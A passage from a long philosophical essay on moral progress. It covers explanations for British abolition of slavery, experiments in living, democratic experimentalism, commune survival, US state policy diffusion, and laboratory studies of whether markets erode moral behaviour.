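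The American Revolution gave this argument a much larger audience. When the colonists objected to British taxes by claiming the rights of British subjects, they were told that British subjects had to obey Parliament, so they claimed natural rights instead. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker who sent antislavery pamphlets all over the colonies and England, asked why enslaved Africans did not have natural rights too. British writers mocked the rebels for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves.

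Neither side meant to free anyone. But each blamed the other for slavery, which people had regarded as the way the world worked, and opposing it became a sign of virtue. In 1772, an English court ruled in James Somerset's case that a slaveholder could not ship a slave out of the country against his will.

A permanent antislavery lobby began work in Britain in 1787. Brown considers Thomas Clarkson its most important founder, because he was the first to imagine a national campaign against the slave trade and did little else until it succeeded. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, but Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. In 1791, enslaved people rose up in Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas. They won and founded Haiti in 1804.

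When the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, a new government took office whose leading members agreed on little except ending the slave trade. It lasted only about a year, but in 1807 Parliament banned the trade. Slavery itself continued in the colonies, and through the 1820s slaveholders had friends in government who let them draft many of the rules meant to restrain them.

A large rebellion broke out in Jamaica at the end of 1831. The next year, the Reform Act gave more people the vote and brought in new members of Parliament, and in 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. Many members worried that freeing slaves without compensating their owners would threaten other kinds of property, so Parliament paid the owners £20 million. It gave the freed people nothing, and required most of them to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices". The apprentices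 protested that they needed no training for work they had done all their lives, and apprenticeship ended in 1838, earlier than Parliament had planned. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war, with a constitutional amendment in 1865.

### Four explanations

Scholars have explained abolition by economic decline, resistance by the enslaved, organised campaigning and honour. These explanations can all be partly true, but each leads us to expect different evidence.

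| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Slavery stopped paying | The sugar colonies lose value before Parliament acts |
| Campaigners changed politics | Old arguments achieve little until people organise around them |
| Honour was at stake | People think slavery wrong for a long time, but act when their reputation suffers |
| The enslaved forced the issue | Freedom goes further where enslaved and freed people help to shape it |

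In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that economic change, rather than a love of liberty, led Britain to ban the slave trade in 1807 and abolish slavery in 1833. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) with trade figures showing that the British slave colonies were still growing and valuable when Parliament banned the trade, and argued that the ban caused their decline. Brown likewise knows of no slaveholding society that gave up slavery because it had tired of it. The economic explanation is more plausible for 1833, when sugar mattered less to Britain, but it doesn't explain why Parliament acted in 1807.

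Brown's own explanation starts from how little people do about things they believe are wrong. He walks past homeless people on his way to work, and he eats meat although he thinks the case against it is strong. Natural rights were a familiar idea for centuries before anyone used them to attack the slave trade. That changed when people found political uses for the idea and then organised. The dates fit this account, since decades of argument among Quakers changed no law, while a lobby formed in 1787 won its first major victory twenty years later. But the campaigners succeeded when Pitt's death and the Reform Act changed who was in power, and they controlled neither event, nor did either have much to do with slavery.

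According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Appiah argued in 2010 that people had believed the slave trade immoral long before Britain abolished it, and that collective shame and honour finally moved them to act. He explained the end of foot-binding the same way. Brown's history fits this explanation well. Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital*, an interview about his book of that name, describes abolition as one way for Britons to restore their moral standing after they lost America. People who signed petitions in Nottingham also gave up nothing by doing so, because the plantations were an ocean away.

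But honour alone cannot explain why opinion turned against slavery, because honour has also led men to fight duels and nations to take pride in conquest. The insults of the 1770s hurt because people on both sides already suspected that slavery was shameful. Honour gave them a motive to act on a moral judgment they had reached in some other way.

### What the enslaved contributed

Elizabeth Anderson argues that powerful people seldom see the wrongs they commit until protest, or even violent resistance, unsettles them, because their power lets them ignore complaints and their biases help them excuse what they do. Anderson (2015) found that American abolitionists' appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated themselves, largely failed against racism. A slaveholder could accept the rule and still think that he would want a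 master if he were black.

Her best evidence concerns what happened after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where people had to work out what free labour meant. The freed people disputed the terms, and she concludes that they won more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them. For example, Parliament had accepted that slavery was wrong but still thought that former slaves needed supervision, a mistake that the apprentices in Jamaica could correct because they had done the work.

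Enslaved people also resisted through argument. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the new state constitution, which said that all men were born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas suggests that the court was receptive to her argument because Massachusetts already had a strong antislavery movement.

Contest alone does not favour the truth. The slaveholders of the American South also organised, and then fought a war. Haiti's revolutionaries won because they were strong enough, and others who were equally right lost. Anderson's claim is more persuasive if the benefit of contest comes from who takes part. A parliament of property owners could hear every argument about property and still not know, or not care, what apprenticeship was like. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) therefore proposes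 judging a moral change by whether the process behind it reduced bias or tested new arrangements in practice. Abolition partly meets this standard, since enslaved people gained influence over the result but had no votes in 1833.

### Neither custom nor a committee

Undirected processes did surprisingly little to end slavery. For thousands of years, owners freed some slaves and others escaped, but this helped individuals without weakening the institution. The customs that did limit slavery protected the in-group, as when Muslims in West Africa resisted the sale of fellow Muslims to Christians. Undirected events mattered mainly because they created opportunities to act against slavery. The quarrel over colonial taxes and the reform of the British electorate both did this, although freeing slaves was not the purpose of either.

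The case for deliberation is stronger, because the Quakers reached the right answer largely by talking, though not everywhere. Quakers in Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small part of the population and did the same work as poor white people, gave up slaveholding. Those in London readily agreed, since hardly anyone in England owned slaves, but at first refused to lobby Parliament. Quakers in Virginia and North Carolina resisted, and in Barbados, which depended on slave labour, others soon silenced the few who opposed slavery.

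These Quaker groups shared a faith and heard similar arguments, and slavery was just as cruel in Barbados. The main difference was how much they stood to lose by giving it up. A process that tracks moral truth should reach the same verdict regardless of who profits, but Quaker deliberation did not. It worked best among people who knew slavery at first hand but did not depend on it. A similar difference in dependence may explain why Britain could end slavery by a vote while the United States needed a war. Slaveholders had allies in Parliament, but Britain itself could do without slavery, while white Southerners thought their society could not.

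Much of the decisive work was organised but not deliberative. Clarkson's campaigners knew what result they wanted and coordinated to win a political fight, rather than to find out together whether slavery was wrong. The rebels in Saint-Domingue and the Union army were organised too, and they won by force. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues in *Making Space for Justice* that social movements, including abolitionism, have been a source of moral inquiry as well as political action. This seems right about the freed people who disputed what freedom meant, but less so about a man who signed a petition because all his neighbours had.

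The older arguments came from people reasoning, and political accidents gave them an audience. Organised campaigners then kept pressing the issue until they could win. A defender of undirected processes can fairly say that no central body planned this sequence and that it depended on dissenters being free to speak. But the people who ended slavery were deliberately trying to change a whole institution, the kind of ambition Hayek distrusted.

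### Was abolition bound to happen?

William MacAskill, who proposed the long reflection, draws heavily on Brown's research to argue in *What We Owe the Future* that slavery could have survived into our own time. The main evidence, according to 80,000 Hours' notes to Brown's interview, is that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, but a lasting campaign against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain and its colonies. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements, so that others could have succeeded if one failed.

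Abolition may have been likely even though the movement began only once. Cheap printing, an elected parliament and a public used to petitioning it all helped the British campaign, and these conditions were new. If they made abolition likely, we would still see only one beginning, because the first successful movement would spread before others had time to form. Haiti is also a partial exception to the single beginning, since enslaved people there ended slavery by force four decades before Parliament abolished it in the colonies. And Brown accepts that there were other possible routes to abolition. Methodist preachers, for instance, grew frustrated with planters who would not let slaves hear the gospel, and might have turned against slavery without the Quakers.

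The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the later stages look much less accidental. A lobby that persists for fifty years will probably find a friendly government eventually, and many countries were extending the vote to more people. Brown agreed. He thinks the unlikely step was forming a movement in the 1780s, and that some crisis over slavery was probable after that.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer disagrees more fundamentally. In *Moral Teleology*, he argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement. On his account, cultural evolution filters norms as each generation learns them from the last, and pressures such as social movements, scientific discoveries and growing societies push in a good direction over time. He adopts a saying that Ralph Waldo Emerson quoted, that "things refuse to be mismanaged for long". Slavery is an awkward case for this view because it lasted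 for several thousand years.

Disagreement about whether abolition was inevitable is partly disagreement about how long we are prepared to wait for it. Suppose that, without the events of the 1780s, each later generation had a 10% chance of starting a successful movement. The chance of a successful movement starting would be about 57% over the eight generations since, and about 90% over 22 generations. Abolition would then be unlikely in any one generation but very likely in the end, and people would remain enslaved throughout the delay. We don't know the real figure, and Brown says that nobody can prove what would have happened. But the long earlier record suggests that people living under slavery could not count on an undirected process to end it.

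### Does the spread of liberal values show that they are true?

Huemer thinks the truth of liberal values best explains their spread, and he sees abolition as part of that change. In a 2016 paper that Cofnas discusses in detail, Huemer defines liberalism as recognising people's moral equality, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Biological evolution is too slow to explain why societies have become more liberal on so many issues, and Huemer thinks it would be a large coincidence if each change had a separate cultural cause.

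Cofnas replies that two ordinary causes could produce the whole pattern. The first is self-interest. Most people have always disliked being bullied, which is why forager bands overthrew their dominant males. Farming then fed bigger populations and armies, which destroyed or absorbed the foragers and brought back rulers. The return to equality was slow because peasants found it much harder to overthrow a king than a few dozen hunters did to restrain a bully. When one group did win better treatment, others demanded the same. In 1791, two years after French revolutionaries declared the rights of man, Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of woman, though French women waited much longer for equality.

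The second cause is empathy, which comes more easily as life becomes safer. People who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it, and richer societies with better policing have less of it. Huemer attributes the fall in Europe's murder rate, from 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to 3 today, partly to a change in values. Cofnas points out that the American murder rate has halved since the 1990s, although nobody thinks Americans used to approve of murder. Cofnas also attributes some opposition to slavery to empathy, since Harriet Beecher Stowe's bestselling novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) set out to awaken sympathy for enslaved people.

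Cofnas also argues that if the American colonists had discovered that people are equal, they would have freed their slaves. He thinks their failure to do so shows that they were pursuing their own interests. But George Washington supported abolition in principle and arranged for his slaves to go free only after his wife's death. It looks more as if he recognised a truth and put off acting on it. People's interests may explain the timing of their actions better than their beliefs.

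The argument about empathy depends on what moral truth is. Cofnas applies Street's argument about natural selection to empathy too, so a realist needs another reason to trust empathy. But if morality is about how well lives go, empathy responds to something that matters, namely suffering. It responds more strongly, though, to the suffering of people nearby.

Sauer thinks that people everywhere already held the same basic values, so he rejects Huemer and Cofnas's shared premise that societies moved away from great initial disagreement. The unease about slavery in ancient law gives his view some support, but agreement that freedom is good did not settle whose freedom counted.

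One way to choose between Huemer and Cofnas is to ask how many societies became liberal independently. If many reached the same values without copying or pressure, it would be harder to call the result an accident, though common interests could still explain it. Abolition offers little evidence of this kind. Britain worked through much of the nineteenth century to suppress other countries' slave trades, so we shouldn't count each country that abolished slavery as a separate discovery. If MacAskill is right that abolition depended on a single movement, Huemer loses one of his best examples. Cofnas discusses a similar suggestion by the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who thinks that societies linked by trade tend to conform to one global culture, which currently happens to be fairly liberal.

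Periods of decline would also help test these explanations. If Cofnas is right, people should become less liberal when they grow poorer and less safe. If people had recognised a moral truth, we would expect more of them to keep believing it, as people still know that the Earth is round after an economic collapse. Fear can make people act against what they know, though, so researchers would have to study what people believe as well as what they do.

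The most useful cases involve those who can neither fight for better treatment nor easily arouse sympathy. Foreigners partly fit this description, and progress on their behalf has been modest. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and only 6% of likely voters in a 2017 survey thought that was too little. Concern for animals has grown although they cannot campaign, which seems to support Huemer's view, but people easily pity a dog or a calf. It would be stronger evidence if people came to make real sacrifices for farmed fish, or for strangers who will be born centuries from now.

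## Experiments in living and government by trial

Slaveholders defended forced labour partly by predicting that free people would not work. In a history of abolition that Sauer summarises, Anderson argues that free sugar workers in Jamaica helped to refute this prediction. On one view of moral knowledge, people generally learn what is good in this way, by trying an arrangement and judging the results. The models of search, including Gaus's, assume that every arrangement already has a score. On this view, the score has to come from people who have lived under the arrangement, and their judgment stands in for moral truth.

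### Mill's argument and Mill's life

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people are fallible and most of their opinions are only partly true, so they need others with different opinions to correct them. He applied the same reasoning to conduct. He thought people should be free to try different ways of living at their own risk, and that the worth of each "should be proved practically".

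Like Hayek a century later, Mill thought custom contains other people's experience, but he called it only "presumptive evidence". Those people may have seen too little or misread what they saw, and what suited them may not suit someone in other circumstances. A person who follows a custom merely because it is the custom also gets no practice in judging.

Mill thought only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice, but that without those people life would become "a stagnant pool". His historical evidence was poor. He credited Europe's progress to the many paths its nations and classes had taken, and contrasted it with China, which he wrongly believed had stood still for thousands of years.

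Mill also argued that people differ in the lives that suit them at least as much as in the shape of their feet. This makes freedom more valuable but limits what anyone can learn from other people's experiments. If a way of life that helps one person stifles another, a commune's happiness is weak evidence about how its neighbours should live. People can learn most from experiments about what they have in common, such as the harm that hunger and loneliness do to them.

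Anderson (1991) argues in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* that Mill's own life was such an experiment. His father raised him on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill realised that he would not be happy even if every reform he was working for came about, and he became depressed. He recovered partly by reading poetry, and concluded that people need to cultivate their feelings and that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Anderson argues that this crisis tested Bentham's theory, and that the theory could not explain it.

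Mill's life is only one case, and he might have recovered for other reasons. He also changed his standard during the trial, as people who take up a new way of life often do. They may come to approve of it only because it has changed what they care about. This objection only partly applies to Mill, because a miserable life is a failure by Bentham's standard too. A trial is most convincing when the way of life fails by the standard the person held at the start.

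Mill did not choose this experiment, however. He gave only mature people the right to interpret experience in their own way, and he defended only experiments that did not injure others. But adults who adopt a new way of life usually raise children in it, and Mill was a small child when his father began the experiment.

### Moral principles as hypotheses

The American philosopher John Dewey extended the idea from ways of life to moral principles. He treated a principle as a hypothesis about what happens when people act on it, and thought they should revise it if the results were bad. In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, the legal scholars Dorf and Sabel (1998) describe the outlook he shared with other pragmatists. In this view, people's goals change as they pursue them, much as a painter's idea of a picture changes while she paints it. People come to doubt a deeply held belief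 when something unexpected happens, not just by deciding to, and they then have to work out together what went wrong.

Suppose a school stops giving marks so that its pupils will be less anxious. After a year the pupils are calmer, but several families have found out too late that their children cannot read well. The teachers now also want parents to be well informed, which was not one of their original goals. They have learned something, because they can point to a fact that would have worried them at the start. If they had simply grown used to pupils who could not read, their goals would also have changed, but they would have learned nothing. One way to tell the difference is to ask people who left the trial as well as those who stayed, since those who stayed are more likely to have adapted.

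Moral hypotheses are easiest to test when they include a forecast. Sauer quotes a list of predicted disasters that never happened, including social chaos after interracial marriage and grave psychological harm from in vitro fertilisation. He thinks people are irrationally attached to existing arrangements, so they need to see an alternative working. Trying out an alternative can settle a dispute between people with different values if both sides agree that chaos would be bad. It does little to persuade someone who objects on principle, or who expects the damage to take a century, as Hanson does with cultural drift.

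### Democratic experimentalism

Dorf and Sabel turned the pragmatists' outlook into a procedure for government, which they call democratic experimentalism. Congress would pay for local programmes in a field such as job training, and each state or city would choose its own methods. In return, each would have to declare its goals publicly and propose ways to measure progress. Officials would compare their results with those of places facing similar problems, adopt what worked, and revise their measures and methods. For example, a city that counts the people it places in jobs might learn from another city that half the people it places leave within a month, and start counting jobs that last a year.

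Dorf and Sabel took the model from manufacturers, many of whom were following Japanese firms. A company would survey the best existing products before designing its own. Separate teams then proposed changes to the design, taking account of one another's proposals, and corrected faults that appeared once production began. Because the teams exchanged so much information, each could notice when another was failing or cheating. Sabel and Simon's *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* contrasts this approach with reforms that borrow from markets and give officials as little discretion as possible.

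The procedure combines undirected variety with deliberate evaluation. Nobody plans the range of programmes, so each city can use what it knows about its own unemployed people, as Hayek would want. But officials then compare the results. Under selection alone, a programme might spread because it was cheap or because a popular mayor had adopted it, whereas here somebody has to show that it helped people find work.

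The choice of measures therefore matters a great deal. Dorf and Sabel treat disagreements about rights mainly as disagreements over how to carry out principles that most people share. This is more plausible for job training than for slavery. A planter and an abolitionist could have agreed on how much sugar an estate produced and still disagreed about whether the workers' freedom mattered. Revising the measures helps only if the people they leave out, or someone speaking for them, can object.

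### Communes: lasting and succeeding

Communes are the closest thing to Mill's experiments in living that researchers have been able to count. Adults join them voluntarily to live by an ideal. Researchers have mostly measured how long communes last.

By this measure, religious communes used to do much better than secular ones. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker 2006) cites a study of 143 American communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious ones, 63% lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. One explanation is that members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting it, while members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death and so cannot find out that the experiment has failed. If that is right, some religious communes lasted because their members could not judge whether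 they had succeeded.

Another explanation is that religious communes ask more of their members. In *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson gives the example of a painful initiation, which deters people who do not intend to stay. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this idea on 83 nineteenth-century communes, using records of the rituals and restrictions each imposed. The more demanding religious communes lasted longer, but there was no such pattern among secular ones. Perhaps people who believe a rule comes from God are slower to ask whether it is worth keeping.

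Bader and colleagues took 550 modern communes from a directory published in 1995 and found out what had happened to 454 of them by 2000. Of the religious communes, 86% had survived, compared with 78% of the others. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for other characteristics in the 233 communes with complete data. Communes that owned their land had about 2.5 times the odds of surviving, and the odds rose by 8% with each year of age. The estimate for size implies that doubling the membership raised the odds by almost 40%.

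This does not prove that religion is irrelevant, since it may have helped some communes survive long enough to become stable. The researchers also lost track of 96 communes. They counted 85 as disbanded, or 19% of those they could trace. If all the missing communes had also disbanded, the figure would be 33%.

None of the factors that predicted survival is evidence that people lived well. A commune that owns its land may last because its members would lose their savings by leaving. Bader and colleagues warn against treating survival as success, since a commune can also succeed by meeting its goals or by influencing the wider society. A commune that fails can still be useful to others. Earth Family Farm, a New Age community in Colorado, ended after eleven years, and a former member blamed poor leadership and the lack of any procedure for resolving conflicts. Anyone founding a commune could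 learn more from that failure than from a commune that survives by expelling its critics.

Israel's kibbutzim are experiments in living that their own members revised. The first was founded around 1910. Members owned property in common and shared income equally, and in many kibbutzim children slept in a communal house instead of with their parents. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily and ran into a financial crisis in the 1980s. From the late 1990s, most let members' pay depend on what they earned, while keeping some support for poorer members. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that more educated members were more likely to leave, and that richer kibbutzim stayed more equal.

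Equal sharing lasted for most of a century, far longer than most secular communes, so it was not simply a failure. The reforms also do not prove that members had discovered a flaw in equality as an ideal. A doctor who could earn three times as much in Tel Aviv had a reason to leave even if she thought equal sharing was fairer. This resembles Vanberg's problem of the cheating trader, because an arrangement can be good for the group and still lose the people it needs. A founder who valued equality and a young engineer who wanted his own house might accept all of Abramitzky's figures and still disagree about whether the kibbutz had improved.

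The children's houses are a clearer case of learning. By the 1990s, the kibbutzim had abandoned them and children slept at home. Some of the adults who made that decision had grown up in the houses, so people who never agreed to the trial eventually helped to end it. But the change took a generation and came too late to affect their own childhoods.

### Do American states copy what works?

In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could "try novel social and economic experiments" without risk to the rest of the country. If this works as he hoped, other states should copy the experiments that succeed. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) distinguishes learning from competition and imitation. For example, a state may adopt a voter identification law because others run by the same party have done so.

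DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they checked whether the states that had were unusually close to it in geography, economy and population, voting, or party control. They then estimated how strongly each kind of closeness predicted that the state would adopt the policy next.

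Until the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was adoption by nearby states. Since 2000, it has been adoption by states under the same party's control. By the estimates for the 2010s, a law that a state would otherwise have a 5% chance of adopting in a given year has about a 7% chance if it has spread mainly among the state's neighbours, and about a 9% chance if it has spread mainly among states that the same party fully controls. Allowing for voters' policy views hardly changed the estimate for party control, which suggests that the pattern doesn't simply reflect what voters want. *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, Grumbach's study of 16 issue areas between 1970 and 2014, also reports growing policy differences between states and a changing role for party control.

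The earlier pattern does not prove that states used to learn, because neighbouring states may adopt the same law when they have similar problems or compete for the same businesses. DellaVigna and Kim looked more directly at what works in a smaller set of 53 policies that economists had evaluated. Party now helps predict the spread of both the effective and the ineffective ones. They did not test whether effective policies spread faster. The evaluations also date from 2012 to 2021, so many legislators must have voted before seeing them.

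Even sorting policies into effective and ineffective required moral judgments. For laws requiring teenagers to get a parent's consent for an abortion, DellaVigna and Kim followed a paper that treated a fall in abortions as probably harmful, because it suggested more unintended births. Many supporters of those laws would call that a success, so the two sides could agree on the data and still disagree about whether the laws had worked.

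Laws also tend to stay in force once passed. DellaVigna and Kim's main database does not record repeals because they are rare. If states seldom abandon a failed law, the number of states that have it is weak evidence that it works. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing laws that expire unless someone makes the case for renewing them. Expiry dates would not help with trials whose effects are permanent, such as letting a language die out or taking the steps that the long reflection would postpone.

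The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans, shows how a government can refuse to learn. The Affordable Care Act offered states money to cover more adults, with the federal government paying the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% afterwards. States that voted more heavily Republican were slower to accept, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited. When Medicaid began in 1966, 37 states joined within two years, and how a state voted did not predict when it joined. Some opponents of the expansion may have thought public insurance wrong in principle, in which case good results elsewhere would not have persuaded them, but the people who went without insurance seldom made the decision.

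Democratic experimentalism relies partly on federal funding to make local governments report and compare their results, and the Medicaid case suggests that even generous funding may not be enough. Dorf and Sabel also expect people to challenge in court an arrangement that violates their rights by pointing to one that works better elsewhere. This could force an unwilling government to learn, but only on behalf of people whose rights the courts already recognise.

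## Markets: laboratory experiments and comparisons between societies

Market exchange is the undirected process that Hayek admired most, and he credited its rules with the growth of the groups that followed them. People have disagreed about how trade affects morals since long before he wrote. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu claimed that commerce softens barbarous manners, and Adam Smith also expected markets to civilise people. Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019) recount in *Where to look for the morals in markets?* that Karl Marx expected markets to bring out the worst in people. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that putting a price on things can drive out norms such as respect for human life.

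If Montesquieu is right, we should expect people who trade more to treat strangers more honestly and fairly. If Marx and Sandel are right, we should expect people to care less about harming others while trading than at other times. Researchers have tested the first prediction mostly by comparing societies, using fairness, trust or cooperation as a proxy for moral truth. They have tested the second mostly in laboratories, where the proxy is giving up money to spare a third party from harm.

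### The price of a mouse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech gave participants in Bonn a choice between money and the life of a mouse. Participants first saw a video of mice dying from poisonous gas. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters kept alive the ones that participants saved.

Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted a mouse's death for 10 euros. In a second condition, a seller who had a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split 20 euros. If they agreed, both were paid and the mouse died. Otherwise, neither was paid and the mouse lived. They played ten rounds, and one round, drawn at random, counted. Of the 36 sellers, 72% were willing to accept 10 euros or less in at least one round. In a third condition, seven buyers and nine sellers traded in one market, and 76% of sellers were willing to do so, according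 to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Prices in this larger market also fell over the rounds. When people traded morally neutral goods, the differences between conditions were small.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that traders who saw others selling cheaply came to think it acceptable. Pennington valued markets partly because people learn by watching one another, but if Falk and Szech are right, people can learn worse norms the same way. However, *Markets Tempt* quotes Falk and Szech as reporting that 22% of traders in the two-person market never traded, and that 27% of people in another version refused even 50 euros.

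### Which condition was the market?

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that Falk and Szech labelled their market and non-market conditions the wrong way round. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and decides alone, like the people in the individual condition. Two people bargaining over a fixed sum are more like a union and an employer. On this reading, the experiment shows that people behave more morally in typical markets than outside them.

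Breyer and Weimann also proposed counting dead mice instead of willing sellers. By that measure the conditions hardly differed, at 45.9% for people deciding alone and 47.7% for pairs. Falk and Szech had argued that a trade needs two willing people, so if attitudes had not changed, only about 21% of the mice should have died (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann correctly replied that someone who would accept 5 euros can trade with someone who wants 14. A pair can always trade if both people would accept 10 euros and never if neither would, but if only one would, it depends on how much each wants. With unchanged attitudes, anything from 21% to 71% of the mice could therefore have died, so the 47.7% figure is little evidence of whether attitudes changed.

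Shops and auctions are both markets, so it is more useful to ask which feature of the bargaining condition changed people's choices.

### Ten rounds instead of one

People in the individual condition chose once, while the traders had ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) varied the number of rounds separately from whether people traded in a market. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs, which pays for surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Of 62 other students, 61 expected most people to call taking the money inappropriate.

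The table shows the share of participants willing to take 10 francs or less. With ten rounds, the result depends on whether we judge people by the lowest price they would accept in any round, as Falk and Szech did, or by their median price.

| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% | 57% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% | 57% |

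Comparing one solitary decision (41%) with ten rounds of bargaining (75%) reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But the market makes no significant difference when the number of rounds is the same, so the extra rounds seem to explain the effect.

Part of this comes from the scoring, because judging people by their lowest price counts anyone who gave in once, but the median also rose. Of those who decided alone ten times, about 40% named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who chose once. The rest changed their price between rounds. Judged by their least generous round, 89% would take 10 francs or less, but judged by their most generous round, only 42% would. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may feel a generous choice entitles them to a selfish one later. The share willing to take the money was stable on average across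 the rounds, so people do not seem to have gradually learned to care less.

This finding is more reassuring about markets than about moral behavior. Outside the laboratory, people buy clothes and meat hundreds of times, and each purchase is a chance to make an exception to their principles. But legislators and ethics committees also face repeated temptation. The experiments compare trading with deciding alone, and participants didn't exchange reasons, so the results don't show whether deliberation would have saved more mice. Bartling and colleagues also stress that their results do not rule out that markets sometimes erode moral values.

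### What prices leave out

Sutter and colleagues tested whether falling prices are a sign of moral decay. They had 640 students trade in groups of ten, and each buyer and seller who made a trade split 21.40 euros. In half of the markets, every trade cancelled a 21.40-euro donation for measles vaccine, enough to protect 50 children, while in the other half trading harmed nobody.

Students made nearly every possible trade when trading was harmless, but fewer when it deprived children of vaccines. Prices depended mostly on whether there were more buyers or sellers, and when the numbers were equal, the harm did not change prices. Falk and Szech's larger market had two more sellers than buyers, so its prices could have fallen even if everyone cared as much about the harm as before.

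This makes it harder to extend Hayek's argument about prices from tin to morals. In the balanced markets, the price did not reflect that some traders had refused to trade out of concern for the children. Their concern showed only in the trades that didn't happen, which an outside observer would not normally see.

Refusing may also achieve little. With nine sellers and seven buyers, at most seven mice can die in a round, and seven still die if two sellers refuse and everybody else trades. Traders can tell themselves that if they don't do it, somebody else will. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) call this the replacement excuse in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, and study how it relates to social norms. Where the excuse is true, a seller who thinks the trade is wrong would do better to campaign for a ban than to abstain. Britain's abolitionists faced the same situation, since a merchant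 who gave up the slave trade left more business for his rivals.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Each of these experiments depends on its designers' choices, such as whether to use mice or vaccines and whether to run one round or ten. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited independent teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 resulting online experiments. One team paid participants a bonus if they claimed to have solved more puzzles than a rival, and measured how much participants lied. Another had participants compete at moving sliders, then asked how much of 50 pence they would give to charity.

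Across the 45 designs that Huber and colleagues analysed, competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had competed would behave worse than one who had not about 52% of the time. Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. Seven designs gave at least some evidence that competition makes people behave worse, two that it makes them behave better, and 36 showed no clear effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they estimate, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The research teams rated one another's designs beforehand, but the ratings did not predict the results.

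A single experiment like the one with the mice is therefore weak evidence about markets in general, whatever its result. The 45 designs also have limits, since participants were strangers online, each experiment took about 15 minutes, and a contest for a bonus need not involve any exchange.

### Societies that trade more

Comparisons between societies usually support Montesquieu. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran economic games in small-scale societies, including some in which people bought little of their food. In games of this kind, a player might decide how much of a sum of money to share with an anonymous partner. According to *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi, 2024), the team reported in 2010 that people behaved more fairly where they bought more of their calories from markets. But this is only a correlation, and people who are already fair to strangers may find it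 easier to start trading. Markets also tend to develop alongside towns and governments, which could themselves affect behaviour.

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for a similar pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. He used a catalogue of 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of a story, image or lesson. For each group he measured how many concepts such as "money" and "profit" appeared in its motifs. He did the same for trust and for emotions such as guilt. He also measured helping relative to selfishness, and universal values such as fairness relative to group-based values such as obedience and family.

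Groups one standard deviation higher on the trade measure were 0.29 standard deviations higher on helping, and between 0.40 and 0.44 higher on the other three measures. The link also held between neighbouring groups less than 100 kilometres apart. Groups whose stories featured education more had less universal values, so the link doesn't look like a general effect of modernisation.

To test whether trade caused the moral differences, Enke used geography. Groups near old trade routes, or where different ecological zones met, had more opportunities to trade and probably did not settle there because of their morals. If geography affected morals only through trade, the moral differences linked to these locations can be attributed to trade. The estimates for universal values were 1.3 to 1.8, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison.

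Such a large increase could mean that the folklore measures trade imprecisely, so that the simple comparison understates the effect, or that geography affected morals in ways other than through trade. Trade routes helped to spread religions, including Islam, and Enke finds that groups who believed in a moralising god scored higher on all four moral measures. Stories also travel along roads, so a tale about a just king might reach a village together with a tale about a rich merchant. Counting words also ignores context, as Enke acknowledges, so a story about a pedlar who cheats everyone who trusts him could raise a group's score for both trade and trust. Enke calls his evidence on causes tentative, which seems right.

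### Markets that began as army camps

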